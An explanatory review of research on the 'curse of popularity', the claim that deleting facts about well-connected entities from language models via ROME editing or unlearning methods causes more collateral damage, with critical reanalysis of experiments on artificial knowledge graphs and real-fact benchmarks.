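# The curse of popularity: side effects of deleting facts about well-known entities from language models

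## What it means to delete a fact, and what popularity means here

The curse of popularity is the claim that deleting one fact about a well-connected entity from a language model harms the rest of the model's knowledge more than deleting one fact about an obscure entity. *The Curse of Popularity* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2024) proposed it after an experiment on small models that had learned only artificial facts. If the claim holds for models that have learned real-world facts, removing a fact about France should damage more of a model's other knowledge than removing a fact about an obscure village.

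A language model learns facts as it is trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It stores them in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each fact depends on many weights that other facts also depend on, so changing those weights to delete one fact may disturb others.

### Facts as a network

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The subject and relation make up the question and the object is the answer. A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, a network with entities as points and relations as links.

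An example graph has six points. France has arrows to Paris (capital) and the euro (currency). Victor Hugo has arrows to France (citizenship) and Paris (place of death). The Louvre has an arrow to Paris (location). The sixth point is Valbrune, an invented village, whose only arrow runs to France (country).

An entity's degree is the number of its links. France has degree 4, Paris 3, Victor Hugo 2, and the euro, the Louvre and Valbrune 1 each. In-degree counts only the arrows pointing to the entity, which represent the facts in which it is the object. Paris has in-degree 3, France 2, the euro 1, and the others 0. In this graph of six facts, the most popular entity is France by degree but Paris by in-degree.

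In the graph, two facts are neighbours if they share an entity, and more distant facts are several steps, or hops, away. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark for deletion methods, defines the task as removing one triple while preserving the model's answers about other facts within a few hops of its subject.

### Why anyone deletes knowledge, and why they rarely retrain

Models memorize private, copyrighted and harmful material from their training text (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025, *OpenUnlearning*). A private citizen may ask a company to erase a phone number. A publisher may object that a model can recite its books, and a developer may not want its model to help with weapons. Facts also go out of date, but then the model's owner usually wants to replace the old answer, not just delete it.

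The thorough way to delete a fact is to remove the material containing it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Doing this for every request is far too expensive, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) notes that requests can be frequent. Retraining therefore serves mainly as the ideal that a good deletion should match, leaving the model as if it had never seen the data.

For a popular fact, even the ideal result of deletion is hard to define. Removing every training document that implies that Paris is the capital of France would also remove much other knowledge about France, and a model could still work out the answer from what remained. It is much easier to say what a model would be like if it had never seen a particular phone number.

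### Editing, unlearning and updating

Short of retraining, developers have three kinds of intervention.

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new object for a chosen subject and relation. For example, an edit might replace Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz as the chancellor of Germany. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method used in the 2024 experiment, does this with a small, calculated change to one weight matrix. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) judge an edit by its efficacy (whether the model gives the new answer), generalization (whether it also does so for reworded questions) and specificity (whether other facts stay the same).

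Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The developer draws up a forget set, the facts to remove, and a retain set, the facts that should survive. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, describe the usual objective as a sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that training pushes down:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

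The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, and the retain loss falls as it gets better at the retain set. α sets the weight of the retain loss. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so each step makes the correct answer less likely. Another version trains the model to reply "I don't know".

Updating by fine-tuning trains the model on new statements in many phrasings and lets the training determine how the weights change. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of teaching a model that the capital of France is Lyon. This kind of updating has the same aim as editing, but its method is closer to that of unlearning.

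Both unlearning and updating often rely on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) describe LoRA as the standard approach to unlearning in large models.

These categories overlap. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), counts model editing as an unlearning technique. In their 2024 experiment, Takahashi and colleagues deleted a fact by editing it so that its subject and relation led to a placeholder entity that stood for "deleted". In the curse of popularity, "deleting" a fact therefore means overwriting it with a new answer. The experiment did not establish whether traces of the old answer stay in the weights.

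Deletions also differ in how many facts they remove. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) is about removing everything a model holds about an entity, such as the actor Jackie Chan. A famous entity has more facts to remove, so the damage might be greater for that reason alone. The curse of popularity is a more surprising claim because each of the deletions being compared removes only one fact.

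### What can happen to the facts

Popularity could affect the result of such a change in three separate ways, and the literature often runs them together.

**Resistance to removal** is how much of a targeted fact someone can still recover after an attempt to delete it. Krishnan and colleagues object that most methods treat the fact that Montreal is a city in Canada just like the phone number of one of the paper's authors. They hypothesize that facts that appear often in the training text are harder to remove. How much a tester recovers also depends partly on how thoroughly they look. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which rewording the questions raised scores on supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

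The curse of popularity concerns **collateral damage**, the loss of facts that nobody targeted. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of unlearning the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", which disrupts the model's recall of other facts, including some with no connection to France. The proposed explanation is that the model's internal activity is very similar from one fact to the next, and the weight change is computed from that shared activity, so it affects facts well beyond the target.

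**Bystander vulnerability** is how likely an untargeted fact is to be lost when another fact is changed. Here popularity describes the fact that may be lost, not the one being changed. Zhang and colleagues measure this only among facts the model answered correctly beforehand. This restriction is necessary because models get fewer obscure facts right to begin with, and a fact the model never had cannot be lost.

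Suppose a tester deletes each of 1,000 facts in turn, always from a fresh copy of the model, and records which facts are gone afterwards. The results form a grid with a row for each deleted fact and a column for each tested fact. The cell where a fact's row meets its own column shows its resistance to removal. The rest of its row shows the collateral damage from deleting it, and the rest of its column shows its vulnerability when other facts are deleted. Damage and vulnerability can differ widely for any one fact, but their averages over the whole grid must be equal because both count the same losses.

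Suppose a tester tries to delete (France, capital, Paris), but the model still answers "Paris" to eight of ten rewordings. The fact scores high on resistance. The attempt removes only 2 of the other 999 facts, so collateral damage is low. But the fact also disappears in 300 of the 999 other deletions, so its vulnerability is high. Suppose also that (Valbrune, country, France) is deleted on the first attempt, that 40 other facts are lost with it, and that it survives nearly every other deletion. If the rest of the grid followed this pattern, popular facts would be hard to delete on purpose and easy to lose by accident, and the curse of popularity would be false.

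In practice, resistance to removal and collateral damage are hard to measure separately, because more aggressive training removes more of the target and tends to damage more of the model's other knowledge. If popular facts are harder to remove, deleting them will take more aggressive training, and the extra damage may come from that training rather than from popularity itself. A fair comparison has to hold something fixed, such as the loss of the model's general ability, which Krishnan and colleagues keep equal when they compare frequent and infrequent facts.

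### Five measures of popularity

Like "deletion", "popularity" has several meanings. Studies measure it in at least five ways, and each measure can rise without the others changing.

| Measure | What it counts | What can raise it on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Degree in an artificial graph | An entity's links in a network that the researchers generated | The rule that places the links |
| In-degree of the object | Facts in a graph that have the same answer | A relation with few possible answers, such as "country" |
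| Wikipedia page views of the subject | Visits to the article about the subject | A news event or a new film |
| Wikipedia sitelinks of subject and object | Links from each entity's database entry to its articles in different languages, added together | Volunteers who write short articles in many languages |
| Co-occurrence in the training text | Passages in which subject and object both appear | Text that names both without stating the fact |

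The 2024 experiment ranks facts' popularity by the degree of the subject, while Zhang and colleagues rank it by the in-degree of the object. The triple (Valbrune, country, France) is very obscure by the first measure because its subject is a little-known village, but popular by the second because many facts in any large graph have France as their answer. Two studies could therefore place this triple in opposite groups.

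Borisiuk and colleagues add the sitelink counts of the subject and object, which avoids that reversal but still measures the popularity of the entities rather than of the fact that connects them. Victor Hugo and Paris are both famous, but a model's training text may contain very little about which street he lived on there at the age of twenty. Co-occurrence counts come closer to the frequency of the fact itself. Krishnan and colleagues count how often the subject and object appear within 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each other in the training text of OLMo, an open language model. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training text, similarly counts the passages that contain both the subject and the answer. Such counts require access to the training data, which most developers do not publish, so other studies use Wikipedia instead.

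Zhang and colleagues compared in-degree, page views, and the number of mentions in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles as measures of popularity for 35,868 entities. They used a rank correlation, on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.31 between in-degree and mentions, 0.24 between in-degree and page views, and 0.35 between page views and mentions. The rankings agree at the very top, where the United States is first on both in-degree and mentions, but diverge lower down. For example, ESPN and Dell Technologies each have an in-degree of at least 15 but appear just once in the sample.

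These correlations are weak, so a finding about in-degree is evidence about connectedness in a particular graph and applies only loosely to fame or to frequency in text. The dataset page for the graph, *FACTPROP*, states that the score does not measure public familiarity. In-degree there ranges from 0 to about 17,000. For example, Apple the company scores 467 and apple the fruit scores 4.

Borisiuk and colleagues report much closer agreement, about 81 percent, between their sitelink scores and a language model's ratings of how prominent each fact is. But one of their two comparisons used only the most popular and least popular groups of facts, where agreement is easiest.

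Takahashi and colleagues built an artificial graph, so they know exactly how popular each entity is, as measured by its degree, or number of links. They turn every fact into training sentences by the same method, so an entity with more links also appears more often in the training text. They therefore use "frequent" and "high-degree" interchangeably. Because the two nearly coincide in this setting, it is hard to tell whether the number of links or the repetition causes the harm.

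## The original experiment on artificial knowledge graphs

In 2024 Takahashi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial knowledge graphs. Because they had invented the facts, they could retest every one after each deletion. Nobody can do this with an ordinary language model, whose facts can't all be listed, so the exact damage from a deletion remains unknown. Artificial graphs also let them create entities with very many or very few links.

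### Two graphs and three sizes of model

Each graph has 200 entities and 50 relations, none of which stands for anything real. The two graphs differ in how the links fall.

In the first, an Erdős-Rényi graph, every pair of entities is equally likely to be linked, so most entities have similar numbers of links. The second, a Barabási-Albert graph, is usually built by adding entities one at a time, with each new one more likely to link to entities that already have many links. A few entities become hubs while most have few links, a pattern known as a power law. The best-connected entity has about 40 links in this hub graph and about 12 in the first graph. Takahashi and colleagues consider the hub graph closer to real-world knowledge. An earlier Japanese version, *言語モデルからの知識削除* ("Deleting knowledge from language models"; Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the difference with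 the baseball star Shohei Ohtani, who has many links, and an ordinary person called Taro Yamada, who has few.

Every entity and relation has five interchangeable names, each a single invented word. A training sentence has three words, which name the subject, the relation and the object, in that order. One fact can therefore appear as 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different sentences. In a test, the model receives the first two words and must supply the third. Any of the object's five names counts as correct.

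The models have the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 6, 12 or 24 layers. They were trained on only 20 percent of the possible sentences, because a model trained on all of them could memorize each one without learning which names belong together. All six models (three sizes for each graph) reached about 99 percent accuracy or more on the full set, including the sentences left out of training. The five names of an entity also moved close together in the models' internal representations. With a training sample of 2 percent, the names stayed scattered.

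### How ROME changes one fact

Takahashi and colleagues deleted facts using ROME, a tool that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study how models store knowledge. ROME looks for the part of the model that recalls a fact, then rewrites the weights there.

The search, called causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the model usually fails to answer "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state matters for recalling the fact.

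Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 statements in a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last word of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, rather than the attention layers, which carry information between words. In the artificial models, tracing pointed to the first feed-forward layer.

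*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later cast doubt on this step, showing that tracing results explain at most 3.2 percent more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone explains. ROME can still work well, but a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored where tracing pointed.

The rewriting step treats the feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. The layer's first weight matrix turns its input into a vector, the key, which identifies the subject. The second matrix, W, turns the key into another vector, the value, which carries what the model knows about that subject. If K holds all the keys and V all the values, then WK ≈ V. To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* and otherwise keeps ŴK as close to V as possible. The solution is

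Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. C summarizes the directions in which keys usually point, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse reduces the change along directions that many keys share. (The 2024 paper on the curse of popularity misprints the definition as C⁻¹ = KKᵀ.) A separate search finds the new value v\*, a vector that makes the model give the new answer.

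For any key k, the layer's output changes by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. When k equals k\*, this product is v\* − Wk\*, the full change from the old value to the new one. ROME is designed to keep the change small for all other keys. The key depends on the subject but not on the relation, because the subject always comes first in the artificial sentences and a GPT-2 model reads from left to right. All facts about a subject under a given name therefore share one key, and an edit to any of them changes the layer's output for all of them by the full amount. The model's other answers about the subject stay the same only if the later layers, which combine this output with the relation, still produce them.

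Meng and colleagues' main test of specificity checks other subjects that had the same original answer, so it does not measure this kind of damage. For example, it checks whether the model still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle after an edit has moved the Space Needle to Paris. The GPT-2 model passed 78.1 percent of these checks before editing and 75.4 percent after. ROME does include one safeguard for the subject itself, a penalty in the search for v\* on changes in how the model continues a phrase like "The Space Needle is a". That phrase has no obvious counterpart in a language of three-word sentences.

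### Deleting a fact and measuring the damage

Takahashi and colleagues use ROME to replace a fact's object with the "deleted" placeholder. They measure the model's accuracy on all facts before and after deleting one fact about subject s. The impact of the deletion is the difference:

I(s) = accuracy before − accuracy after

Takahashi and colleagues calculate an impact for each entity, measured as the drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls from 99.9 to 99.3 percent, the impact is 0.6 percentage points. In the Japanese version, they say they always deleted a fact with the same relation, which keeps differences between relations from affecting the comparison.

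| Graph | Layers | Correlation of degree with impact | Largest impact (points) | Mean impact (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Even | 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Even | 24 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Hub | 6 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Hub | 12 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.09 |
| Hub | 24 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.09 |

In the hub graph, impact follows degree very closely. The figure for the 24-layer model is probably lower only because the relationship is not linear. When Takahashi and colleagues returned to the experiment in 2025, they used a rank correlation, which does not assume a linear relationship, and it was highest for that model, at 0.94.

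The mean impact of a deletion is almost the same in the two graphs. Hubs concentrate the harm in a few deletions but do not make deletion much more harmful on average.

### Whether the damage is catastrophic

In the worst case for the 12-layer model, one deletion lowers accuracy only from 99.9 percent to about 98.8 percent, although the paper's title calls the side effects of deleting facts about popular entities "catastrophic".

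Other researchers have seen ROME do far more damage than a loss of one percentage point. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that some single edits made each of three ordinary language models collapse. It measured collapse by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which rose above 1,000. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) examines "disabling edits", single changes after which a model can no longer do useful tasks and may just repeat one word.

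Takahashi and colleagues concede that the impact is small in absolute terms, but argue that real models store so much knowledge that the overall effect would still be considerable (one percent of ten million facts, for example, is 100,000).

This reply assumes that the share of lost facts stays the same as the store of knowledge grows, which is doubtful. In a Barabási-Albert graph, the largest hub's number of links grows roughly with the square root of the number of entities. With 100 times as many entities, the largest hub would have about ten times as many links, but its share of all links would be only about a tenth of what it was. If a deletion mostly damages facts about the hub itself, the percentage of facts lost would shrink in the same way.

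### Popular subjects have more facts to lose

The impact score counts a lost fact in the same way whether it is about the same subject or something unrelated. The correlation may therefore have a simple explanation that the 2024 paper does not test. The following calculation is not from the paper, and its numbers are assumed.

Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts, and every edit spoils one in ten of the other facts about the edited subject and nothing else. Editing a hub with 60 other facts spoils 6 of them, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Editing an obscure entity with 5 other facts spoils half a fact on average, which lowers accuracy by 0.05 points. Degree would then predict impact almost perfectly, even though no damage had spread beyond the edited subject and the facts about both entities were equally fragile.

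The 2025 follow-up, which Takahashi and colleagues presented at a workshop on interpreting language models, provides much of the missing evidence. It uses the same kinds of graph and models with identical accuracies, but separates facts that share the edited fact's subject from facts that share its relation. Between 99.0 and almost 100 percent of the facts with the same relation survived an edit, compared with only 17 to 57 percent of the other facts about the same subject.

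Another calculation from the published figures suggests that damage to the subject's own facts is enough to account for nearly all of the average impact. With 200 entities, each is the subject of one in 200 facts on average. Each subject has five names, and ROME computes its key from only one, so an edit directly affects about one in 1,000 questions. Multiplying this fraction by the share of same-subject facts lost gives the expected mean impact if nothing else is damaged.

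| Graph | Layers | Same-subject facts lost | Expected mean impact (points) | Reported mean impact (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 43% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Even | 12 | 60% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Even | 24 | 64% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Hub | 6 | 52% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hub | 12 | 75% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Hub | 24 | 83% | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The estimate is rough, since it assumes that an edit damages the subject's facts only under the name used in the edit. But if the damage were equal under all five names, the impacts would be about five times as large as those reported. The agreement between the estimate and the reported impacts suggests that the edits did little harm to unrelated facts. It also raises the possibility that the "deleted" fact remains available under the subject's other four names. The follow-up does not resolve this, because it tests rewordings of the relation but not of the subject.

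"Catastrophic" would better describe what happens around the edited subject. In the 24-layer hub model, changing one fact about an entity destroys on average five out of six of the model's other facts about that entity. The damage is not limited to popular entities, since the models trained on the even graph, which has no hubs, also lose 43 to 64 percent.

Popularity might still make each fact more fragile. At every model size, same-subject facts survive less often in the hub graph than in the even graph, and the hub graph's average gives extra weight to hubs because they have more facts. Takahashi and colleagues also measured how far each edit moved the model's representation of the subject. In the 6-layer and 12-layer hub models, edits that moved the representation further tended to have larger impacts (rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.71), which they take to mean that firmly embedded subjects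 need more forceful edits. In the 24-layer model, the correlation was about zero. Hubs may simply have both larger movements and more facts to lose. A clearer test would compare the percentage of same-subject facts lost for hubs and for obscure entities, but the follow-up gives only averages over all edits.

The facts about a subject that disappeared tended to have relations that the model represented as similar to the edited relation. In the 6-layer model of the even graph, the average similarity was 0.59 for affected facts and 0.49 for unaffected ones.

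### What the comparison between the graphs can show

Takahashi and colleagues conclude from the weak correlations in the even graph that a model's response to deletion depends on the structure of its knowledge. The correlations could also be weak because degrees in the even graph reach only about 12, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. For example, the correlation between height and weight would be much weaker in a group of people who were all nearly the same height, even if the relationship between the two were the same as in everyone else.

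The relationship also appears in the even graph. The follow-up describes it as not significant, but its table gives rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.33, with a probability of at most 0.0002 that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong. Comparing entities with the same number of links across the two graphs would be more informative. If they do the same damage in both, the shape of the graph has no separate effect.

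Degree and frequency rise together in this corpus. Repeating an obscure entity's sentences until its names are as common as a hub's could separate them. If the damage comes from the number of facts a subject has, the repetition should have little effect on it.

The authors acknowledge that they used only one method, ROME, which was built for replacing facts. They say that further work must check whether traces of a deleted fact remain and test knowledge in natural language. Zhang and colleagues later ran such natural-language tests with fine-tuning. According to the follow-up, another limitation is that each artificial name is a single token, whereas real names often consist of several tokens and a large model interprets them according to context.

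### Severe damage without hubs

A related experiment shows that ROME can do much greater harm in an artificial knowledge graph where every entity is equally popular. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) arranged 2,048 entities in three separate circular orders. The relations link each entity to its neighbours up to four steps away in either direction, so every entity has the same number of links. They trained a two-layer model on these facts, then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour.

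The damage depended on how far the false answer lay from the true one around the circle. At one step, recall of the original facts fell by about 2 percentage points. At two steps it fell by about 67 points, and at three or four steps by about 75 to 77. Recall of facts from circles that the edit had not touched fell about as much. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points.

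Nishi and colleagues trace this to the model's internal layout of the entities, which forms a ring like the one in the data. They measure the distance between every pair of entities before and after an edit, then calculate the total change relative to the original distances. This measure, which they call representation shattering, rose from about 2 for one-step edits to about 28 for four-step edits. A similar pattern appeared when they edited the order of the months in Llama 3, a model trained on real text, although that test applied 36 edits rather than one.

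The contrast with the one-point losses in the hub graph may arise because each fact on a circle constrains many others. An entity there cannot move without contradicting its neighbours, whereas the links in a random graph do not imply one another. The result also suggests a variable that the 2024 experiment did not control, the internal distance from the old answer to the new one. Every deletion there changed the answer to the same "deleted" object, but that distance could differ between facts, and Takahashi and colleagues did not report whether it was greater for hubs.

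## Unlearning experiments on real-world facts

Unlearning experiments on models trained on real text remove many facts in one round of training rather than one at a time. They therefore test a claim related to the curse of popularity, namely that removing a set of popular facts does more harm than removing the same number of obscure ones.

### Three losses and a score

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers. Let P be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and let NLL be the ordinary training loss, the average of −log P over a set of questions. F is the forget set and R the retain set. Three common methods train the model to lower these losses:

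- Gradient ascent: −NLL(F)
- Gradient difference: −NLL(F) + λ × NLL(R)
- Negative preference optimization (NPO): (2/β) × the average over F of log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

Gradient ascent has no term to protect other facts, and its loss has no lower bound, so training still updates the model just as strongly after it no longer gives the answers. Gradient difference adds a retain loss with weight λ.

NPO compares P with P₀, the answer's probability before unlearning. With the usual setting of β = 1, the gradient of its loss with respect to log P is 2r/(1 + r), where r = P/P₀. At the start r is 1, so the gradient is 1, as in gradient ascent. Once an answer has become a hundred times less likely, the gradient is only about 0.02, so NPO does little to further suppress facts that the model no longer gives.

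The usual score is ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. The recall version takes the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the correct one, in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. A wrong answer can therefore score high. For example, "Supreme Court of Australia" scores 0.75 when the correct answer is "High Court of Australia".

### Frequent facts are harder to remove

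Krishnan and colleagues first tested how hard facts are to remove in a setting where they controlled how often each fact appeared. They invented 10,000 people and wrote a biography and six questions for each. The biographies of one person in six appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. They then trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on all the biographies, but on the questions about only half of the people. After training, the models could answer about 80 percent of the questions about the other half.

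Next, they made the models unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent group or an equally large infrequent group. They tested the result by asking the questions and by giving the model the start of a biography to complete. When the smallest model unlearned people's employers, its accuracy on the questions fell below 20 percent for both groups, but its accuracy in completing the biographies stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group. Testing only the questions would have made both deletions look equally effective.

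The same pattern appeared in the larger models and with a simplified version of NPO, but not when the models learned to reply "I don't know". Those models still completed at least 98 percent of the biographies in both groups, so the training had removed almost none of the facts.

Every invented person has the same number of attributes, so popularity here means only repetition, not more links as in the artificial graphs. The biographies show that repetition alone can make a fact harder to remove, but not whether it also increases the harm to other facts.

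Krishnan and colleagues tested unlearning of real facts in OLMo-7B with three sets of questions about country capitals, book authors, and a mixture of facts from Wikipedia. They sorted each set by how often the subject and answer appear close together in the model's training text, then divided it into three equal groups. The typical count in the top group was at least 100 times that in the bottom group. They made the model unlearn 100 facts from either the top or the bottom group and used the middle group as the retain set.

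When unlearning caused an equal loss of general ability, OLMo could still answer more reworded questions about frequent facts than about infrequent ones. In some runs, its answers about frequent facts became as bad as those about infrequent ones, but it still scored at least 99 percent on true-or-false questions about the frequent facts.

This result also implies that removing a given share of frequent facts causes more collateral damage than removing the same share of infrequent ones, provided that further training increases both forgetting and damage. Suppose that by the time a model's general ability has fallen by 5 points, it has lost half of the infrequent facts but only a quarter of the frequent ones. To remove half of the frequent facts as well, the developer must keep training, and general ability will fall by more than 5 points.

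### Comparing damage at unequal forgetting

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) measured the damage directly using UNLamb, a benchmark of 11,600 facts ranked by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. In the main test, the forget set is either the most popular tenth or the least popular tenth of the facts, and the retain set is the middle 80 percent. Two smaller tests cover retained facts that share either a subject (about 200 facts) or an answer (about 1,700) with the forget set.

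They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on all 11,600 facts, then unlearned one forget set at a time. Besides the three methods above, they tried RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the model's internal activity on the target facts in a random direction and tries to keep its activity on retained facts unchanged. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Method | Targets | Target facts | Retained facts | Same subject | Same answer |
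|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Obscure | 0.969 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| Before unlearning | Popular | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | Obscure | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.836 | 0.765 |
| Gradient ascent | Popular | 0.191 | 0.409 | 0.318 | 0.564 |
| Gradient difference | Obscure | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| Gradient difference | Popular | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
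| NPO | Obscure | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| NPO | Popular | 0.411 | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.834 |
| RMU | Obscure | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.518 | 0.597 |
| RMU | Popular | 0.882 | 0.596 | 0.389 | 0.696 |

Gradient ascent on popular facts lowered the score for retained facts from 0.989 to 0.409, compared with 0.867 after gradient ascent on obscure facts. This difference is consistent with the curse, but the model also forgot far more of the popular targets. With the same learning rate (the size of each training step) and the same number of passes through the data, the score for the popular targets ended at 0.191, compared with 0.633 for the obscure ones. Some or all of the extra damage to retained facts may come from this greater forgetting of the targets.

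The paper's other tables allow fairer comparisons. One covers three learning rates with 15 percent of the facts in the forget set. With NPO, popular targets fell to 0.059 at the middle rate, and retained facts scored 0.223. Obscure targets fell to 0.047 at the highest rate, and retained facts scored 0.187. Deleting popular facts therefore did slightly less damage at nearly equal forgetting.

Another table gives results for different values of λ in gradient difference, with a forget set of 10 percent. Retained facts scored 0.90 when obscure targets had fallen to 0.71, and 0.94 when popular targets had fallen to 0.68. This is again the opposite of what the curse predicts. Each setting had only one run, so such small differences may be due to chance, but neither comparison supports the curse.

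RMU is the exception. It removed less of the popular targets than of the obscure ones, yet the score on retained facts ended slightly lower for the popular targets (0.596 against 0.622). The same happened with the 15 percent forget sets at the highest learning rate. These gaps are small compared with the damage RMU did in every one of those runs.

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove, but their LLaMA results are mixed. Gradient difference and RMU removed less of the popular set, while gradient ascent and NPO removed more. UNLamb also scores the target facts on the same questions used for unlearning, so it could miss knowledge that appears only when the form of the question changes, as happened in the biography test.

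LLaMA also hardly knew the obscure facts before fine-tuning, when it scored 0.051 on the least popular 15 percent and 0.536 on the most popular. It learned nearly all the obscure facts during fine-tuning, just before unlearning, but already knew many of the popular ones. The comparison therefore confounds popularity with when and how the model learned a fact. The smaller LLaMA models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, scored only 0.160 and 0.211 on the obscure tenth even after fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about whether the effect grows with model size.

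The damage in UNLamb looks different from the damage in the artificial graphs, where ROME mostly harmed other facts about the edited subject. After gradient ascent on popular targets, facts that shared a subject with a target scored 0.318, not far below the 0.409 for retained facts in general. The larger number of facts about popular subjects cannot explain losses this widespread.

General ability seemed almost unaffected. The same run lowered accuracy only from 0.670 to 0.659 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. This is weak evidence, because Krishnan and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores can hold steady while a model gets much worse at answering open-ended questions.

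Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, gave nearly the opposite result under the same settings. Deleting obscure facts with gradient ascent lowered the model's score on those facts from 0.46 to 0.25 and its score on retained facts from 0.50 to 0.40. Deleting popular facts lowered the score on them only from 0.91 to 0.85, and the score on retained facts stayed at 0.50. The amount of forgetting again differs too much between the two groups to show whether deleting popular or obscure facts does more damage to retained facts, although the result fits the claim that popular facts resist removal.

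### A closer match, after fine-tuning

DUET, the benchmark from *Anatomy of Unlearning*, avoids one of UNLamb's problems by including only facts that LLaMA-3.1 8B could state at least roughly before any fine-tuning. The main experiment uses facts about cities, with the 482 most popular or 482 least popular as the forget set and 500 others to measure retention. Borisiuk and colleagues ran it on the model as Meta released it and on a copy they had fine-tuned on all of DUET's facts. The table shows how ROUGE-L scores changed.

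| Model | Method | Obscure targets | Retained facts | Popular targets | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Gradient ascent | −0.637 | −0.058 | −0.729 | −0.256 |
| Fine-tuned | Gradient difference | −0.231 | −0.003 | −0.715 | −0.229 |
| Fine-tuned | NPO | −0.559 | −0.046 | −0.572 | −0.141 |
| Released | Gradient ascent | −0.216 | −0.154 | +0.152 | −0.007 |
| Released | Gradient difference | −0.227 | −0.092 | +0.142 | +0.013 |
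| Released | NPO | −0.242 | −0.081 | +0.156 | +0.017 |

In the fine-tuned model, NPO lowered the scores of popular and obscure targets by almost the same amount, but removing the popular ones did three times as much damage. This is the most closely matched comparison supporting the curse in either benchmark. The gradient ascent results also support it, with slightly more forgetting of popular facts and more than four times the damage.

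However, this match in forgetting depends on the score. When Borisiuk and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer was correct, NPO lowered accuracy by 0.25 on obscure targets and by 0.59 on popular ones. Accuracy on retained facts fell by 0.03 when the targets were obscure and by 0.18 when they were popular.

Relative to the amount forgotten, the popular deletion still did more than twice the damage. But damage doesn't grow in step with forgetting. In UNLamb's test of λ, lowering popular targets from 1.00 to 0.68 cost retained facts about 0.05. The next 0.30 cost 0.16, and the next 0.15 cost 0.24. A run that goes further will therefore look worse per fact forgotten, whatever its targets are. (The judge itself may be unreliable. It accepted only 77 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers about obscure facts before unlearning, when they matched the reference answers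 almost word for word.)

The effect also disappeared outside the city facts. In a smaller test with 500 targets and 500 retained facts from several topics, the fine-tuned model scored 0.482 on popular targets and 0.668 on obscure ones after unlearning with NPO. Retained facts scored 0.741 and 0.731, respectively. The model forgot more of the popular facts, but this did not further harm its other knowledge. The two other methods gave similar results.

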